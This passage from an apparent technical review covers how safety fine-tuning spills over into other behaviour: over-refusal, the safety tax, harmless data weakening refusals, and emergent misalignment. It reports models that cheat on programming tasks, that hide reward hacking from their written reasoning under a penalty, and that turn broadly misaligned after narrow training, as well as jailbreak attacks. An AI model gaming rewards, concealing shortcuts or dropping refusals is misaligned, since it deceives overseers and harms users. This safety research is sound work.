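m = log p(y_ref | x) − log p(y_help | x)

A positive margin means that the refusal is more likely than the helpful answer. Each loss is a negative log-probability, so m is the loss on the helpful answer minus the loss on the refusal, and its gradient is g_help − g_ref. Let g_H be the average gradient of the harmful prompts paired with refusals. A training step on them changes the weights by −η g_H, which changes the margin by

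Δm ≈ η (g_ref · g_H − g_help · g_H)

The margin rises if the harmful gradient overlaps more with the gradient for refusing the look-alike than with the gradient for answering it. Chen and colleagues found that it usually does.

The change in the margin, Δm, has two parts, so that Δm ≈ η (A + R), where A is the contribution from the ten shared directions and R is the contribution from all the others. If A is positive and larger than the size of R, the margin must rise for a small enough step.

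Suppose a model has two weights and the first is the only shared direction. Let g_H be (3, 1), g_ref be (2, 0) and g_help be (1, 2). The harmful gradient g_H overlaps g_ref by 6 and g_help by 5, so both answers become more likely, but the refusal gains more. The difference g_ref − g_help is (1, −2), which gives A = 3 and R = −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the margin by about 0.01.

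### How well the prediction worked

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 harmful prompts and 200 look-alikes that they had kept out of training. For three models and five random seeds, they used the checkpoint after each of five passes over the training data. At each checkpoint, they calculated the predicted change in each look-alike's margin, took one step along the harmful gradient, measured the actual change, and then restored the weights.

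| Model | Look-alikes for which A exceeded the size of R | Median ratio of A to the size of R | Rank correlation, predicted and actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 76.5–79.5% | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.3–74.3% | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79.6–83.7% | 1.24 | 0.35 |

For most look-alikes, a step on harmful prompts should therefore push the model towards refusal. The share of look-alikes for which this holds stayed about the same throughout training. However, the directions outside the shared ten matter more than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that R should be small because the ten directions hold 82% to 89% of the harmful gradient's squared length. But the median ratios imply that R is typically at least 80% as large as A, so a forecast that used only the shared directions would often be far off.

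The correlations are positive in all three models, but far weaker than the near-perfect match that Garima and colleagues found for single steps in a digit classifier. The step may have been large enough for curvature to matter, or the measurements may have been noisy. Rounding may also have contributed, because a single step changes the margin very little and Chen and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

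The test supports a weak prediction of which look-alikes will move most in one step. The researchers took every measurement after at least one full pass over the data, so this is not a forecast from the starting checkpoint. They also did not compare the predictions with over-refusal at the end of training.

Over the whole run, the average margin moved in the opposite direction.

| Model | Margin before training | After ordinary fine-tuning |
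|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.187 | −0.086 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.215 | −0.093 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.159 | −0.081 |

The run also trained on helpful answers to look-alikes and ordinary questions, which pushed the margin down, so this result isn't a failure of the formula. A forecast for the run would need the gradient of all 500 examples. A developer who looked only at the refusals in the dataset would have predicted more over-refusal and been wrong on average.

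A forecast would also save little time here, because with a dataset this small it is almost as easy to train the model and test it. For Llama 2 7B, computing the harmful gradients and their shared directions took 2.17 minutes, and the whole fine-tuning run took 9.53 minutes.

### Removing the shared directions

If the shared directions cause over-refusal, removing them should reduce it. Chen and colleagues removed the ten directions from the gradients of the look-alikes' helpful answers. They left the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged, because the model still has to learn to refuse those prompts. Their complete method also trains the model to separate the activations of harmful prompts and look-alikes, but they tested the projection on its own as well.

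Removing part of the gradient that teaches the model to help can lower the refusal margin further. In the two-weight example, the helpful gradient is (1, 2), and a step along it with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.03. The step makes the helpful answer more likely, but it also makes the refusal more likely, because the two gradients overlap in the first weight. Removing that weight's component leaves (0, 2). A step along this gradient raises the likelihood of the helpful answer slightly less but no longer raises that of the refusal, so the margin falls by 0.04. In the real models, the condition for this benefit held for about 70% to 76% of look-alikes. How strongly it held had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.33 with how much the projection lowered each look-alike's margin by the end of training.

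The projection alone raised compliance in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five over-refusal benchmarks. On OR-Bench-Hard, compliance rose from 58.1% to 66.0% for Gemma, from 66.0% to 72.0% for Llama 2 7B, and from 59.0% to 70.0% for Llama 2 13B. The share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, a test with harmful requests, fell by at most one percentage point.

The table compares several projections on Llama 2 7B.

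| Part removed from the gradients | Compliance, XSTest | Compliance, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 66.0% |
| Ten shared directions of harmful gradients | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Average harmful gradient only | 91.1% | 69.9% |
| Conflicting parts only (PCGrad) | 89.3% | 67.0% |
| Ten main directions of ordinary examples | 79.6% | 51.2% |
| Ten random directions | 84.9% | 59.7% |

PCGrad made little difference, perhaps because it changes gradients only when they conflict. Here, over-refusal comes from positive overlap, since training the model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones. A developer who checked only for gradient conflict between the datasets could miss this problem.

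The last row is hard to explain. The LoRA run trained more than a million weights, so ten random directions should contain almost none of the gradient, and removing them should barely change training. Yet compliance on OR-Bench-Hard fell by more than six points, while repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points. Some other difference between the runs may have affected the results. Until someone explains that drop, a six-point rise from removing the harmful directions is weaker evidence than it looks.

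Reducing the weight of the harmful examples gives separate evidence that they contribute to over-refusal. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight, Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 92.3% to 96.7% on OKTest, another over-refusal benchmark, and from 66.0% to 68.6% on OR-Bench-Hard, though it didn't change on XSTest. But safe answers on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%, so the same examples had taught the model to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts.

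### The safety tax

Safety training can also weaken skills that have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or, especially for models that reason at length before answering, the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, then

safety tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

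The tax is eight points if a model's score on a mathematics test falls from 70% to 62%, and zero if the score rises.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first thorough study of the alignment tax found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models was the most effective remedy tested, but some loss remained.

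*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had lost some of their safety when they learned to reason. Further training on safety data restored much of it but made the models worse at reasoning. Training on the DirectRefusal dataset lowered accuracy by 15.2 points in a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model and by 14.6 points in another model, LIMO. A second dataset, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety. The datasets are hard to compare because SafeChain may have done less damage only by changing the model less.

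Safety training doesn't always lower accuracy so much. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Gemma and Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples never lowered accuracy by more than 1.9 points on four general benchmarks. Their data included 200 ordinary requests, and their benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which fine-tuning may affect less than long chains of reasoning.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a way to predict the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability from safety training, without gradients. Developers often train a model on safety answers written by people or another model, and these can be very different from what the model being trained would write. The paper found that reasoning suffered more when this difference was larger. Rewriting the answers to be closer to the model's own style improved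 average reasoning accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 30.2% with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% with R1-ACT, without reducing safety.

This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting increases with how far a model's answers have moved. Unlike their KL measure, the gap can be measured before training, by checking how unlikely the safety answers are under the starting checkpoint. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, unlikely answers have a large G, but which skills they affect depends on K.

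Gradient overlap includes both factors, so in principle it could predict which skills will suffer. *Safety Tax* compares scores before and after training, and the 2026 work on refinement relates the damage to the distance between answers. Neither tests whether gradient overlap predicts the damage. Cai and colleagues compared safety gradients with gradients for general usefulness, but they did so to rank attention heads. A direct test would measure the gradient overlap between each of several safety datasets and correct mathematical solutions at the starting checkpoint, then compare the datasets' ranking by overlap with the losses in accuracy after training.

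### Removing knowledge or refusals from one domain

Unlearning that reverses the training step also reverses the forecast. If g_F is the gradient of the hazardous answers and g_B is the gradient of some harmless skill, one step changes the loss on that skill by

ΔL_B ≈ +η (g_F · g_B)

When training raises the loss on dangerous answers, it also raises the loss on harmless answers whose gradients overlap positively with theirs. Answers about how viruses spread and answers about making viruses more dangerous use many of the same facts, so their gradients may well overlap. If the inner product is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step raises the loss on the harmless answers by about 0.02. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning* describes damage to closely related expertise, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't by itself show that gradient overlap caused the damage.

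A forecast of side effects from the starting checkpoint is likely to be too low for this kind of unlearning. The push from a training token with probability p has size 1 − p, so it grows as unlearning lowers p. If a hazardous token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the push grows from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying the first step by the number of steps would miss this ninefold increase. Developers therefore limit how far unlearning goes, or train on examples of the knowledge they want to keep.

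Removing refusals from one domain can similarly weaken refusals in others. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer security researchers' questions about malware, but wants it to keep refusing questions about weapons. Let g_M be the gradient of the malware answers. For a weapons question, the refusal margin changes by η (g_ref − g_help) · g_M, where g_help is now the gradient of a dangerous answer. If g_M overlaps more with g_help than with g_ref, the refusal weakens. The developer should therefore use refusals in the other dangerous domains as a probe set, as well as testing ordinary skills.

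### Narrow training that improves other behaviour

OpenAI has reported some large, beneficial side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with invented conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A baseline model received the same amount of training on only the standard data.

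The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. The subjects tested included deception, health advice and cheating on programming tasks.

Since the conversations covered twelve domains, some of these gains could have come from overlap in subject matter with the tests. In a narrower experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the special 5%. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and was significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The reverse experiment, which left out health and science, improved results on health tests. Overlap in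 subject matter therefore can't explain all the gains.

A forecast of side effects needs the planned reward as well as the prompts, because the reward scales each answer's gradient. In another experiment, the researchers kept the conversations but replaced the special reward with one for general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model wasn't significantly better than the baseline on any of ten tests, whereas the original reward had improved scores on seven. A forecast based on the prompts alone would have predicted the same side effects for both models.

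Jagadeesh and colleagues propose as an explanation that a model has broad tendencies, such as honesty, that affect its behaviour across many tasks. Their evidence is behavioural. Across OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. If tasks share such tendencies, their gradients might overlap too. A developer could check this by sampling answers from the starting checkpoint, scoring them with the planned reward, and comparing the resulting gradient with gradients from probe sets in other domains. This would predict side effects only for the start of the training run.

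The trained model also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. We can't tell from this comparison whether the special reward was responsible, because any long reinforcement-learning run might have had the same effect.

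### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how a safety measure can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google didn't release any model from it.

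During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less, although it comes from only two runs.

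The penalty had the same weakness as a dataset that contains only refusals, because more than one change in behaviour could satisfy it. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Writing about them less may need only small changes to a few words, while taking fewer can mean giving up reward on tasks the model can't solve honestly.

Google's figures are counts of words and solutions, so they don't show whether gradients at the start of training would have predicted the outcome. To attempt this prediction, a developer would need a probe set with three answers to each task: an honest attempt, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and the same shortcut left unmentioned. With only the first two, the developer could correctly predict that open cheating would become rarer but miss the increase in silent cheating.

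## When harmless training data weaken refusals

Refusing harmful requests is a learned skill that later training can erode. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even training on ordinary data can have this effect. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 requests that the developers' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

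| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer about 20 to 22% of the time.

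Newer models can lose their refusals after far less training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 Alpaca examples and tested them on the same 330 requests. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Extra refusal training beforehand lowered the starting rate to 0%, but 100 harmless examples then raised it to between 60% and 86%. Llama's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, more than the mild loss of other skills that Guo and colleagues describe, so some of the lost safety may be part of wider damage.

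*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that refusals fail too quickly, and too unevenly across tasks, for chance overlap between gradients to be the cause. If so, it should be possible to identify which harmless examples weaken refusals.

### Scoring each example before training

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, scored every example in Alpaca and Dolly by its gradient overlap with two small probe sets. One had ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other had the same requests with safe answers. If g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two sets, the score of a training example z is

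score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

This is the formula for the change in the refusal margin with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts weaker refusals. He and colleagues scaled the gradients to equal length, as in LESS. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually either refuses or begins to help.

Subtracting the overlap with the safe answers matters because harmful and safe answers to the same request share a prompt, so their gradients have a lot in common. A training example whose gradient overlaps with those of the harmful answers can still strengthen refusals if it overlaps more with those of the safe ones.

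He et al. fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on different sets of 100 examples and tested each model on 520 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the answer the highest harm rating. The attack success rate before fine-tuning was 0%.

| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest score | 3.8% | 17.5% |
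| Highest overlap with harmful answers only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest overlap with harmful answers only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

The figure of over 70% in the abstract came from Alpaca examples whose internal activations, rather than gradients, resembled those of harmful examples. The activation method was less reliable than the gradient method. It reached only 31.8% on Dolly and ranked a set of school mathematics problems backwards.

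The full score separated dangerous examples from safer ones in both datasets, though on Dolly the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than randomly chosen ones. Ranking examples only by their overlap with harmful answers was useless. On Dolly, the examples ranked safest this way produced nearly ten times the attack success rate of those ranked most dangerous.

The sign of a single overlap was misleading too. Random examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with the harmful gradient, which predicts that training on them makes harmful answers less likely. Yet this training raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%, possibly because refusals lost even more probability than harmful answers did.

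He and colleagues computed the scores from the starting checkpoint, so they are true forecasts. However, the researchers appear to have chosen some details of the method after seeing what worked, and these details affect the results. When the probe set had five harmful examples instead of ten, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. A developer building a probe set for the first time might do much worse than the main results suggest.

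### Lists, sums and the first few words

Many of the highest-scoring examples were lists or mathematics questions. He et al. therefore used keywords in the instructions to find Alpaca examples of each type, and chose 100 of each at random. Fine-tuning on the lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on the mathematics questions gave 56.3%. Keyword selection thus achieved most of the 66.5% rate reached by gradient selection, but nobody would have known which keywords to use without first looking at the gradient results.

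Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists, while leaving the questions unchanged, raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is strong evidence that the format of an answer can weaken refusals whatever its subject.

Harmless training data can weaken refusals, probably because a refusal depends heavily on its opening words. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes this among the main explanations for why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. If a model learns to begin its answers with "1.", it becomes less likely to begin with "I'm sorry", and once it has started a numbered list, it is most likely to continue with the first step.

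Training a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses may carry a similar risk. Developers do this to reduce over-refusal, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when it also makes models comply with harmful requests. The formula predicts this side effect whenever the gradient for answering the harmless request overlaps more with the gradient for harmful answers than with the gradient for refusals.

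### A score that ignores direction

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, found damaging examples without any probe set. They began with the inner product of an example's gradient with itself, which is its squared length. More than 90% of the examples that this picked out had very short answers, and models trained on them gave harmful but very short replies. Guan and colleagues therefore added a term that favours longer answers:

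score(z) = log(‖g(z)‖² + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and rated the harm in its answers to the 330 policy-breaking requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly. Training on random examples gave 1.13 and 1.21, and training on examples chosen by He and colleagues' method gave 3.52 and 3.40. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 3.55.

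So a score with no information about direction did about as well as one based on direction. Longer gradients move the weights further, and perhaps a large enough move in almost any direction disturbs refusals. Alternatively, the long gradients may also be the ones that point towards harmful answers. Guan and colleagues don't report the overlaps that would decide between these explanations. Length can't fully explain the damage, because He and colleagues removed it from their score and still found the damaging examples.

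### When the least conflicting examples do damage too

Guo and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflict protects a model. They used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the original, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned each version on 100 random Alpaca examples, on the 100 whose gradients had the lowest cosine similarity to a harmful gradient, and on the 100 ranked lowest by Guan and colleagues' method.

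| Starting model | Random examples | Lowest cosine with harmful gradient | Lowest by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Examples with the lowest cosines did less damage than random ones in every version, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. With the second method, one of the three comparisons gave the opposite result. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't its main cause.

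The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The first method uses only the harmful gradient, and He and colleagues had already found that this ranking fails. Their 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest overlap gave 53.1%, almost the same as the new figures. When they also took the safe answers into account, the lowest-scoring examples gave 3.8%. Guo and colleagues didn't test that version. Their second method measures the length of gradients, so its results provide little evidence about conflict.

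The results for random examples are harder to reconcile, since they were 13% in the earlier study and 76% in the later one. Both studies used full fine-tuning, so LoRA doesn't explain the difference. They also used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but differed in the model, the harmful requests and the judge.

Guan and colleagues used the same 330 requests as Guo and colleagues but tested the older Llama 2 model. After training on random Alpaca examples, its average harm rating was 1.13. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, at most 13% of the answers can have been rated 2 or higher. Even if a judge counted all of those as successful attacks, the success rate would be far below 76%. The model is therefore the most likely cause of the difference. Random examples also did more damage to a newer model in experiments by He and colleagues, where the attack success rate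 for Llama 3 8B was 25.9%.

Some harmless data seem to be safe to fine-tune newer models on. *DataShield* (2026), which ranks examples without using gradients, tested Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Training on the 1,000 examples it ranked least risky left the models safer than before fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.

LoRA can change the outcome for a developer, but it doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The table shows the attack success rates Guo and colleagues reported for the original models after training on Alpaca.

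| Model and method | Before training | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning eliminated most refusals, while LoRA left the models slightly safer than before. A forecast based on the gradient of the original weights would be the same in both cases, so it would also have to account for the training method. It would have to account for the amount of data too, because LoRA protected Llama much less with 5,000 examples.

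### Why ten refusals can repair the damage

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

Part of Guo and colleagues' evidence comes from Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's output probabilities. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of refusals to one group of weights in the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. This increase may be a result of the weakened refusals rather than their cause, because the team estimated Fisher information from the gradients of refusals, and those gradients grow whenever refusals become less likely.

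They also converted the activations in each layer into scores for possible first tokens. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for tokens that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for tokens that begin a helpful answer rose earlier and ended up higher. The model therefore still had information that favoured refusal.

In another test, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. Almost no computation happens between the last layer and the output, so this copy should restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage occurred. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model override the safe model's activations.

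The best support for the account is that refusals were easy to restore. Further training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both model families, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues also made the model begin its answers with an apology, without changing its weights. This reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version of Llama with the most safety training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, so the apology didn't always restore refusals.

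A model couldn't learn from ten examples which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived. But it could learn from them to refuse too often. Guo and colleagues checked the model's general skills after the repair but report no test of over-refusal.

The quick recovery also fits what Chen and colleagues found about over-refusal. The gradients of different refusals share a few strong directions, so a training step on one refusal should strengthen many others, and these steps are large when refusals have become unlikely. The same shared directions could make refusals easy to lose if training on harmless data happens to move the model the opposite way.

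### When some of the data are harmful

Conflict is easier to detect when the training data contain openly harmful answers. Yi, Li and colleagues (*SafeGrad*, 2025) mixed such answers into an ordinary dataset in different proportions and compared the gradient of the mixture with that of a safety objective.

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

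The cosine falls steadily as the harmful share rises, as the theory predicts. A cosine of 0.02 for clean data should mean that training on them doesn't harm safety, but Yi and colleagues didn't check this. They measured harm by giving the trained models 1,000 harmful prompts and counting the answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. They report these counts only for mixtures with a harmful share of 5% to 25%.

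Those results show that fine-tuning can do considerable damage even when the cosine is small. At a harmful share of 5%, the model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of the prompts after ordinary fine-tuning. Linear interpolation between the first two cosines in the table gives about 0.006 at that share, so the conflict in the average gradient was probably close to zero. The unsafe rate rose to 51.0% at a harmful share of 10% and hardly changed at higher shares, although the cosine kept falling. Averaging over a dataset can hide a few harmful examples that conflict strongly with safety, and these may matter more once the model has learned the other examples.

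The clean data also differed from Alpaca because they came from narrow tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a film review. Yi and colleagues trained with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. A cosine near zero in that setting is no reason to expect full fine-tuning on general instructions to be safe.

SafeGrad uses the projection from PCGrad to remove the part of each training step that conflicts with safety, and adds a step on 100 safety examples. When 20% of the training data was harmful, 54.1% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, and 32.7% were unsafe when the safety examples were mixed into the data. Projection reduced the unsafe share to 11.7%. Training the model to match the original model's full output probabilities on the safety examples, instead of just the refusals, reduced it to 4.4%. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell by about one point.

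Some of the improvement from projection may come from SafeGrad's use of a batch of safety examples at every step, which gives them more influence than they have when mixed into a larger dataset. Still, removing gradient conflict seems more useful here than it was in multi-task learning, perhaps because the harmful examples directly contradict the safety examples.

### Filtering a million examples

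If overlap identifies damaging examples, removing them should make a model safer. Reddy and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3. They used SimpleLoRIF to score each example by its overlap with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and called the result SafeTulu.

They then trained several models on SafeTulu and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. For comparison, they trained the same models on the full dataset and on versions with a different 20% removed. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

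| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Language-model judge | Method of He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The improvement of up to 22% reported in the abstract is relative. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of its original value. For the 8B model, removing examples at random produced almost half of the improvement, so part of that gain did not depend on which examples were removed.

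The language-model judge rated how unsafe each example looked, and removing the worst-rated 20% made little difference to the three smaller models. This supports the idea that gradients contain information that isn't visible in the text. The method of He and colleagues also had little effect. It had been good at finding the 100 most damaging examples in a small dataset, but that is a different task from ranking nearly 200,000 examples well enough to choose which to remove.

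These tests measure resistance to jailbreaks, not how often a model complies with plain harmful requests. The gains were smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually over several turns. Its success rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen and from 42.7% to 39.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. Over-refusal stayed about the same for Qwen, fell by about four points for Llama 3.2 1B and rose by less than two points for Olmo, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

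Removing more data eventually undid the benefit. Reddy and colleagues tried different amounts with Llama 3.2 1B.

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

One likely reason is that the filter also removes safety training data. At the 20% setting, it removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets designed to teach safe behaviour. The scores used only overlap with unsafe answers, and a refusal shares much of its gradient with a harmful answer to a similar request. Subtracting overlap with safe answers might protect these examples, though the weak results for He and colleagues' method suggest that this wouldn't be enough by itself.

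Reddy and colleagues did all the scoring with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, rather than with the starting checkpoints of the models they trained. The scores were still useful for three model families and for a model 13 times larger. Filtering this way takes much less compute, and the result suggests that some of the risk depends more on the data than on the particular model. However, the scores only rank examples, and don't predict the attack success rate or how much data a developer should remove.

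The removed examples may indicate which kinds of training data weaken refusals. In one mathematics subset, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as average to remove examples in which the model's Python code had failed to run. It also tended to remove simple coding requests and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach the model to comply immediately in general, but they call these patterns suggestive, not established. Training on versions of the dataset that each leave out one pattern would test this idea and show whether a simple format filter could replace the gradient-based one.

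## When narrow training changes a model's character broadly

Besides weakening refusals, some narrow training changes how a model behaves on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for ordinary Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. In one example, the user asked for code to copy a file under a new name, and the code also let every user of the computer change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

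The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer, and a misaligned answer counted only if it was also coherent.

Fine-tuning on a control dataset of secure code did not cause broad misalignment. A second control, the educational dataset, kept the insecure answers and changed only the requests, so that the user explained that the flawed code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Fine-tuning on it mostly did not cause broad misalignment either. A developer who inspected only the answers would predict the same side effects from the insecure and educational datasets. A gradient depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the developer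 could in principle use gradient overlap to distinguish them.

### Other data and other models

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice caused none. In mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, 25% incorrect health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the data.

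GPT-4o itself had written the bad answers in these datasets after being told to be wrong, so training on them might have just copied the effect of that instruction into the model. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding incorrect answers still made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned, so the misalignment doesn't depend on copying answers written under such an instruction.

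According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found the effect in much smaller models too, including some with only half a billion weights. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. Training a single weight matrix with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of misaligned answers: 26.8% for training on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice, each measured over 1,344 answers.

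But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on that task.

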